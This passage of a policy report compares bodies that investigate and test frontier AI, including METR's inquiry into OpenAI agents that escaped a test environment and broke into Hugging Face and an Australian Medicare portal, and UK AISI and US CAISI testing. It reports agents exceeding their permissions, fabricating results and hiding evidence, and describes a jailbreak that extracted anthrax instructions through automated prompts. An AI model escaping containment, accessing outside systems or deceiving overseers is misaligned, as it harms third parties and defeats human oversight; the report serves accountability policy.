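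The board has recommended that equipment since 2008. A bill to require it passed the Senate unanimously but failed by one vote in the House in February 2026. The board then published a comparison of its recommendations with a rival House bill to show where that bill fell short (WTOP News, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’*, 2026).

Some of the FAA's refusals may be reasonable, because the board does not have to pay for its recommendations or fit them in among other projects. The separation means that the regulator has to refuse openly and that someone else judges its reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the regulator will act.

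The board already investigates some automated systems. In March 2026 it found that drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free driving technology. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, noted that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash. This is a problem for AI investigations too, because even investigators with strong legal powers can't obtain records that nobody kept.

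### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity was much weaker. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members were cybersecurity experts from several government agencies and private companies who kept their ordinary jobs while serving. Gizmodo's *Trump’s DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* lists reviews of a flaw in widely used software, a hacking group called Lapsus$ and a 2023 break-in to Microsoft email accounts.

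The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Microsoft did, but in its April 2024 report the board still concluded that the company could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture was inadequate. The board attributed the break-in to hackers linked to China. Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key they used, and it had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months.

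The Microsoft review shows that a board can be frank without legal powers, at least when the company cooperates. Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, so refusing would have been awkward. A company with less government business might have declined to answer.

The board's dependence on the executive was a more serious weakness. In January 2025 Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quoted a memo that presented the dismissals as a way to end the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked operation that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies.

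According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said that the review was at an early stage and that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. A former member expected any successors to start from scratch. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had worked with two other Homeland Security committees, warned that the new committees would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. In May 2025, four senators were still asking the department to re-establish the board, according to *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

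A department can dismiss every member of a board that exists only by executive order, but closing the NTSB would take an act of Congress. A statute does not fully protect a board's members, however. President Trump dismissed NTSB member Alvin Brown in May 2025, though the board continued its work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents. Some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack an outside company.

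Hugging Face detected the break-in and stopped it without outside help, KQED reported. It used a Chinese open-source AI model to do so, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, dates the agents' escape to around 9 July and the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until the weekend of 18 July, when staff found evidence in its logs. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to the FBI.

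Public bodies played a small part. Rozen reported that on 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Apart from the FBI's receipt of the report, this was the first visible federal response. MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders had asked the administration for an independent investigation. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general made their own requests.

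California did have an office to receive reports. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the governor's emergency office (Cal OES), describes a confidential channel for developers to report critical safety incidents under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. But a Cal OES official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how an incident could fall outside SB 53's reporting requirements. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might have to finish investigating before it knew whether it had to report.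 If it did, the law would require little more than the date and a brief summary.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the attack and also let in two people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their investigation, which differed from the NTSB's in several ways.

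OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered the models, their instructions and what the agents did. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards worked, whether OpenAI had handled the incident well or the fixes it planned.

The investigators saw about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind most of the activity.

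OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI was more helpful than these terms required. It planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, which at first contained only about 285 records. METR substantially expanded and revised its report because of the later data, so the original visit alone would have produced a much poorer one.

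METR, which needed an invitation to investigate, wrote that it knew a critical report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. It stood by its conclusions. An investigator with subpoena power would have less reason to worry about losing future access.

The three investigators also had too much material to read in full, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. A public investigator would need independent tools as well as legal powers.

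The restrictions mattered most in determining the cause. OpenAI's own inquiry found evidence that training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR could not check this because training was outside its scope. In aviation, the manufacturer would supply such evidence and the investigating board would decide what it meant.

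### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reported that OpenAI had confirmed the access.

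| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| OpenAI discovered it | Weekend of 18 July | August |
| OpenAI gave notice | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

Most of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and only better monitoring, not a duty to report known incidents, could have shortened that part. But OpenAI also waited between 10 and 40 days after discovering the access, depending on when in August the discovery came. The company may have needed time to confirm what its agents had done, and it was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack. The owner of a system still needs early notice, because it has to check for damage itself and old logs may expire.

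### Receiving reports, containing damage and finding causes

The two incidents required different kinds of work, and an office that is good at one may be poorly suited to another.

An office that receives incident reports needs them early, before anyone knows how serious an incident is. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple first notice, with details to follow once the developer has contained the incident. The office also needs staff who can recognise a pattern across several companies. Private and international databases already list AI incidents, but the Federation of American Scientists considers them better suited to public accountability than to government use.

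Responders may have only hours to contain damage, and Hugging Face did so largely on its own. A government office that took on this job would need technical staff on duty at all times and legal power over the developer. A July 2026 bill would give Homeland Security that power (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Containing an AI incident can make it harder to find the cause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from running the model to see when the behaviour recurred. An AI law could require developers to preserve a secure copy of the model for investigators, as airlines preserve flight recorders.

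One office could reasonably receive incident reports and direct the emergency response, since both jobs need people who can act at night and at weekends. The investigators should be separate from that office, because they may have to conclude that it responded too slowly or missed a warning. Their findings would also help whoever sets priorities, for example by showing that next year's budget should pay for tests of monitoring as well as of hacking ability.

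### Proposals for an investigation board

Senator Edward Markey has proposed a statutory board that would fill much of this gap. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that would have subpoena power and no regulatory duties, and would have to publish its findings. The president would appoint its five members, with Senate confirmation. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses.

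| Investigator | Legal basis | Can compel evidence | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Statute | Yes | The board |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | No | The board, within Homeland Security |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Agreement with OpenAI | No | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Markey's proposed board | Bill | Yes | The board |

The proposal corrects the main weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board. It would also let investigators examine failures of government oversight, which is why the NTSB is separate from the FAA. Recommendations would have more influence if the law required a regulator to respond to them, but the United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI.

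The proposed board would concentrate on cybersecurity, especially in federal systems and critical infrastructure, but many AI failures do not involve a break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents that METR had documented by May 2026, including agents fabricating results and hiding the evidence. A case in which an agent deceived its developer without damaging an outside system might fall outside the board's remit, though it could reveal as much about future danger as one within it.

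METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst incidents. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower findings sooner. This is faster than NTSB investigations, and it needs to be because a developer may have replaced the model within a year.

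An Australian case would raise a further difficulty for any American board. In aviation, an international convention normally gives the investigation to the country where the accident happened and lets the manufacturer's country take part. AI has no equivalent agreement, so Australian investigators could have a damaged system in their own country while a company in California held most of the evidence.

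### An early warning system

An investigation board starts work after something has gone wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a system that would act earlier, when a developer or tester discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. Reports would go to a clearinghouse in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Staff there would sort the reports and pass them to specialist agencies. If a model could find flaws in old industrial software, for instance, the federal cybersecurity agency would confirm this ability and arrange for the model to help operators fix the flaws.

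The clearinghouse would cost about $8 million a year at first and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Its staff would receive and sort warnings, and separate agencies would respond to them. This division makes sense because no single office is likely to have experts in nuclear weapons, disease and hacking. But it works only if each agency has enough staff to act on the warnings it receives.

The proposal built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the government. It warned that a later administration might overturn the order, and it asked Congress to put the reporting duty into law, which would have made the duty harder to remove. The Trump administration later rescinded the order (Fortune, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026).

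Warnings about abilities might not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during a test of the ability that such a system would report. Another sign was that, as OpenAI has said, its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. A useful system would therefore have to collect reports of unexpected behaviour as well as test results. The federation's plan partly allows for this, with working groups on deception and loss of control.

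In November 2026, US House members from both parties launched a caucus that will act partly as a rapid-response body after AI failures (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It will rely on members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to work out what happened, and it cannot compel a company to answer its questions.

According to PYMNTS, a House bill that its sponsor describes as an early warning measure would require companies to report certain incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. If the Medicare access had counted as one of those incidents, OpenAI would have had to report it by 7 September at the latest. That report would have gone to the Commerce Department, so someone would still have had to tell the Australian government.

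## The UK AI Security Institute: testing split from policy

UK AISI needs developers' consent to test their models before release. In November 2023 the government separated this testing from its work on promoting AI but kept both in the same department.

### The division of November 2023

The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had announced that April, which Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired from June. The taskforce had three jobs, which were to evaluate the risks of frontier models, find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute took over the research and evaluations, with Hogarth as its chair, while the other two jobs stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as policy functions, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023).

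This mainly separated testing from promotion, the two missions that had conflicted in the American nuclear and offshore agencies. It did much less to separate priority-setting from operations. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), allowed the institute to adjust its activities within a broad mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute's test developers could therefore largely decide which tests to build.

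The separation was only functional, because the institute was a directorate of DSIT and both sides answered to the same secretary of state. The institute also did some policy work. Antony Declercq led the government's work on designing institutions to regulate AI security while he was the institute's head of institutional strategy, according to his RAND staff profile. New Zealand's reformers would have classed that work as policy advice and given it to another department.

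In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption all moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. A new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 body, drives the overall strategy, including the use of AI for economic growth. The institute therefore still shares a department with the officials who promote AI, but both now work much closer to the prime minister.

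### Who directs the institute

No statute sets a fixed term or a special appointment procedure for the institute's director, so the government can choose and replace the institute's leaders as it would those of any other part of a department. Henry de Zoete, the director in late 2026, had previously advised a prime minister on AI. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

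These dual roles give the prime minister an adviser who understands the tests. But they also weaken the separation between priorities and operations, which creates the risk of provider capture that worried New Zealand's reformers.

Ministers set broad priorities and sometimes specific tasks. On 30 November 2026, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Within those limits, the institute writes its own research agenda.

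The Treasury makes the largest funding decisions. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that, before the October 2026 Budget, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a separate National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The chancellor, not the institute, decided how much to spend on general AI testing and on biological threats.

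Who controls publication is less clear. The founding paper promised to share findings where the government could do so safely and appropriately, so officials decide what is appropriate. The institute regularly publishes technical results, but its advice to ministers can stay private. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, it warned Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute published the letter the next day because Burnham asked it to.

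### Staff, money and computing power

The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, as well as teams for policy, operations and strategy. It receives £66 million a year, which may not include the money from the October Budget. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year. The UK institute also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion and can award over £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

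Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, gives a larger figure of £240 million for 2025. That is almost four times the annual budget, so it probably covers several years of funding.

The institute describes itself as a start-up inside government and recruits from companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. One of its research directors came from Google DeepMind, and another runs a laboratory at Oxford. Xander Davies, who leads its attempts to break models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Early access to unreleased models and the computing power to study them probably help attract such people. Hiring from AI developers brings in scarce knowledge but increases the risk of capture, because some staff may hope to return to those companies.

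Reorganisations make it harder to keep specialists. After Burnham abolished DSIT, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute did not have to merge with another testing body, so its staff may have experienced less disruption than those whose work was split among several departments.

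### From access to a published result

An evaluation begins with a voluntary agreement, after which the company lets the institute use a model, usually before release. The company can limit what it shares, because it does not have to share anything. By April 2026 the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

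*مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of Satariano and Mozur's New York Times report, describes a team trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused when the testers asked in several ways. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step method. In another test, the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the latest version of ChatGPT.

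The institute gives its results to the developer. Davies told the reporters that companies try to fix the weaknesses and tell the institute what happened. That is the testers' view of the arrangement. It may well work, but no law requires a company to fix a weakness or to let anyone check the fix.

The institute also informs the security services and publishes some of its work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Mythos but withheld it from the public because the company feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, and it published results six days after the announcement. Security experts widely cited those results.

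Publishing a test result does not always let the public judge the product. The New York Times agreed, for security reasons, not to name the chatbot in the anthrax test. Withholding the name was sensible while the weakness remained, but it also protected the developer from embarrassment.

### When a company or its government says no

The institute depends on American companies. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

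On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Reports differ on how much access the institute had lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described an American block on all foreign testing bodies, whereas The Indian Express noted that British ministers had never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not name all the models being tested, so it is unclear from his announcement whether they included Mythos 5.1.

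If a developer refuses access or ignores a finding, the institute can ask again, tell ministers or say so publicly. It cannot order a repair, impose a fine or delay a release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release, so the institute cannot pass the problem to a body with stronger powers.

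### The argument over legal powers

Companies may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them. The founding paper also argued that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies can tell each other, so the institute could act as a trusted intermediary. For example, if testers find a way around one company's safeguards, they can warn a rival whose model may have the same weakness. The institute says its close relations with developers give it privileged knowledge of how they build their models.

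Testers who only give advice can also report faster. A regulator that wants to order a fix normally has to prepare evidence that will survive an appeal, whereas advisory testers can report a serious but uncertain result within days. AI testing produces many such results, because failing to make a model do something dangerous does not prove that nobody else could.

The Mythos evaluation supports both arguments. It shows that an evaluator without legal powers can get access to a very sensitive model and report on it quickly. It does not show that Anthropic would have refused a regulator, since drug companies and airlines give regulators confidential information when the law requires it. Voluntary access also suited Anthropic at the time, because a government evaluation made its warnings about the model more credible. Such access would be harder to get from a developer that expects bad results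 and has a release date to meet.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches how AI affects society, thinks the voluntary approach requires too little of developers. Nuala Polo, who leads its work on British policy, said the government's October announcement offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Even a duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and it might apply to operators of essential services that are attacked rather than to the companies whose models caused the attack.

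Her criticism matters for the institute because better testing cannot make up for a lack of duties on developers. If the institute found that a model would help a beginner attack a water company, and the developer released it anyway, the government would know about the danger earlier than before but could do little except help water companies prepare. In his October speech, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to compel them.

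Legal powers would not have solved the dispute over American access. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer under pressure from the White House might delay the British release. A model that stays on American servers can still attack computers abroad, including British ones, as Australia found when OpenAI's agents entered its Medicare portal. Legal powers would be more useful against a company that wants British customers and faces no such pressure from its own government.

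### From "safety" to "security"

The name change in February 2025 shows how much of the institute's work ministers can redirect without Parliament. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced it at a security conference in Munich. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including producing child sexual abuse images.

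Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, which was only partly true. The founding paper had listed four areas for early tests:

- dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber-crime or biological weapons
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and manipulation
- the strength of safeguards
- loss of human control

The institute still works on three of these. It has also kept part of its work on society, researching how AI could influence people's views. Its current research no longer includes bias and discrimination. The minister could remove them in a speech because no statute had assigned them to the institute, much as James Lee Witt could close most of FEMA's war planning as its director.

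The redirection was fairly mild, and some of it was probably good management. Other public bodies already dealt with discrimination, while few could test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. But it was mild because Kyle chose to limit it, and another minister could use the same method to end tests for loss of control or move the testers to work on helping British companies. On the day of the redirection, Kyle also announced a new agreement with Anthropic to use AI to help the economy, so the department was seeking the company's help with growth while its testers looked for faults in the company's models.

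The change also left other public bodies to deal with risks such as discrimination. Parliament's human rights committee devoted much of its 2026 inquiry to discrimination and privacy. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, told the committee that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which it considered equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. The institute has almost four times as much money and far more technical staff, but ministers have told it to concentrate on other risks.

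### The institute's own incidents

In July 2026, agents in the institute's test runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Testers take this risk whenever they give a capable agent tools and internet access, but a test without these may miss what the agent would do in ordinary use.

The incidents raise the question of who oversees the institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses three conditions for accountability: outsiders can see what a body has done, a competent forum can make it explain itself, and that forum can impose consequences. The institute meets the last condition least well. Parliamentary committees can question and criticise it, but only the ministers who direct it can change its leaders, budget or procedures. Those ministers also rely on its reputation abroad, which gives them a reason to prefer correcting problems quietly.

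The government has not proposed an outside investigator for such cases. In October it asked the institute, the culture and digital department and the National Cyber Security Centre to develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. The institute has useful experience for that work, but it should not also judge its own conduct, just as the FAA should not investigate a collision that its air traffic rules helped to cause.

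Narayan also promised to examine how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could ensure proper reviews of serious AI incidents. If the reporting duty covers only the operators of essential services, as Polo fears, it will not apply to a test run that damages nobody's systems. A simple remedy would be to require the institute to report its own incidents to someone outside its chain of command and to publish a summary once the systems involved are secure.

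### Unit, executive agency or statutory body

Public bodies in Britain can take several legal forms, which give ministers different degrees of control. The institute has the simplest form: it is a unit of a department. An executive agency is also legally part of a department, but it has its own chief executive and accounts, and a published document sets out what ministers may decide. A statutory body is a separate legal entity under an Act of Parliament.

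| Form | How it begins | Who runs it from day to day | Powers over companies | How ministers can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of a department | Ministerial decision | Officials in the department | Any that the law gives its minister | Ministerial decision |
| Executive agency | Ministerial decision | Its own chief executive | Any that the law gives its minister | Ministerial decision |
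| Statutory body | Act of Parliament | Its own board or commissioners | Those in its Act | Usually a new Act |

An executive agency can be a powerful regulator if Parliament gives its minister the necessary powers. Britain's medicines regulator is an executive agency. In a committee hearing in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, said that nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator, and asked why AI should be different (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). Her comparison is a good argument for legal powers, but the medicines regulator has them without being a separate statutory body.

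Making the institute an executive agency would be quick because it needs no new law. The agency's founding document could let the chief executive choose the tests, leave the overall budget with ministers and specify who decides on publication. This would also make the relationship between the agency and ministers easier for outsiders to understand. A minister could still rewrite the document, so this arrangement would not have prevented the 2025 change.

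Burnham's government used this kind of separation in July 2026, when it announced a new delivery agency to run civil service recruitment, pensions, security vetting and the government car service at arm's length, with ministers setting the outline but not managing the daily work. In the same announcement, it brought the AI testers into the centre of government. Vetting is easier to separate than AI testing because ministers can count cases and delays, whereas nobody can yet specify an adequate test of a frontier model well enough for ministers to simply order one.

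A statutory body would have the best protection from sudden redirection, because its Act could list its duties and require it to publish its findings. The Act would not protect its income, however. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has a statute, but its budget is frozen. UK AISI has no statute, and its independence depends on ministers continuing to treat it well. So far they have valued its advice and repeatedly increased its budget.

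### Parliament's call for a single regulator

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for a dedicated AI law and a new oversight body. It found that no single body coordinated AI regulation, and thought the law let developers pass too much responsibility to the organisations that use their systems.

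According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the new body would monitor risks, set codes of practice, require companies to be open about their systems and impose sanctions. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that it could also test systems before they reached the market and withdraw dangerous ones. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted it to set policy as well, which would combine priority-setting, rule-making, testing and enforcement in one organisation independent of ministers. The committee also wanted to put UK AISI on a statutory basis.

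Existing regulators preferred a body that would coordinate them. At least 13 British regulators deal with AI in some way, and those that gave evidence in February argued that a general-purpose technology needs people who know each sector. They thought a shortage of money and staff was a bigger problem than a lack of powers. Ludlam and colleagues, who are lawyers, also doubted that one body could understand both healthcare and legal services well enough to regulate AI in each.

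These objections apply more strongly to using AI than to testing frontier models. A hospital regulator knows more about diagnosis than a central AI office would, but has no special knowledge of whether a general model can escape from a test environment. The witnesses also admitted that their powers begin only when someone uses a system. A narrower law could therefore leave hospitals and banks to their present regulators and create powers only over the developers of the most capable models.

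In its November response, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a statutory basis for UK AISI, and said it would keep the present framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Later that month Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check that developers were managing the risks, though Britain's own independent experts still need the developers' permission to do this.

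Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs and which can set priorities. It could compare the institute's requests with those of other departments, and give the testers a budget and a list of risks without choosing each test. Its members will need technical advice to do this, probably much of it from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute's directors wrote of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques in the letter Burnham published on 30 November. They may be right, but the committee has no separate body of experts to check their claims or to advise whether more testing is the best use of the next £120 million.

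## The United States executive branch: CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

A well-funded testing institute advises Burnham's cabinet committee. President Trump has also asked a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate AI policy, but his government's specialist testing centre is small and lost two directors in 2026. A June 2026 executive order gave the main decisions about testing to intelligence and security agencies. Neither the Force nor the testing centre has its own statute.

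### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate companies, which suited a policy that relied on their cooperation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, reports that leading developers had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow government guidelines on testing.

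A standards agency was also a sensible host because nobody had agreed on how to test frontier AI, and some basic problems remain unsolved. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a fuller copy of the AP story, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking will pass the agent even if it made a huge mistake on the way. But housing the institute at NIST gave it no powers beyond NIST's own, so it could not make a company hand over a model.

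In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the centre kept testing for dangers. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that from early in the administration it worked with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to check whether their models could hack or help someone develop weapons. Wallsten's claim that the mission was completely transformed therefore describes the centre's publicly stated purpose better than its testing.

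The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, when an order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is still $10 million a year.

CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its budget. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and left within a week. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July, and the administration did not say why. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that his departure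 left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November.

CAISI has also become more secretive. It had published assessments of open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it revealed little about its methods. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

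### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave most of the government's new work on frontier AI to agencies other than CAISI. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI and names NIST once, among the bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

The order is mainly about computer security. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one that reaches a certain threshold of advanced cyber capability in classified tests. A model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting White House advisers and other security officials.

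| Body | Role in the order |
|---|---|
| NSA director | Decides which models are covered |
| Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Develop the classified tests and design the voluntary access framework |
| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs |
| CISA | Directs civilian federal agencies to improve their defences, and helps hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools |
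| NIST | Gives advice on the tests and the framework |
| Attorney general | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The NSA's role combines priority-setting with operations. It chooses the threshold, which determines how much danger is enough to concern the government, and it helps develop the tests that measure that danger. Giving the NSA this work makes sense because it knows a lot about hacking and can compare a model's abilities with secret techniques. But if the threshold is too high or the tests miss something, the people who designed them will be the best placed to notice.

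The order sets out a voluntary procedure for giving the government early access.

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to count as a covered frontier model.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They might include companies that run power grids or other critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.
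4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and public release.

The 30 days may end well before public release, although many people describe them as a review before that release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government's access could begin on 30 January, 30 days before the partners' access, so officials might learn of a problem three months before the public could use the model. If the developer released the model to everyone on 1 March, officials would have only 30 days.

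The arrangement resembles what Anthropic was already doing with its Mythos model. According to Fortune (2026), the company had limited the model to a small group of partners, and it announced access for another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

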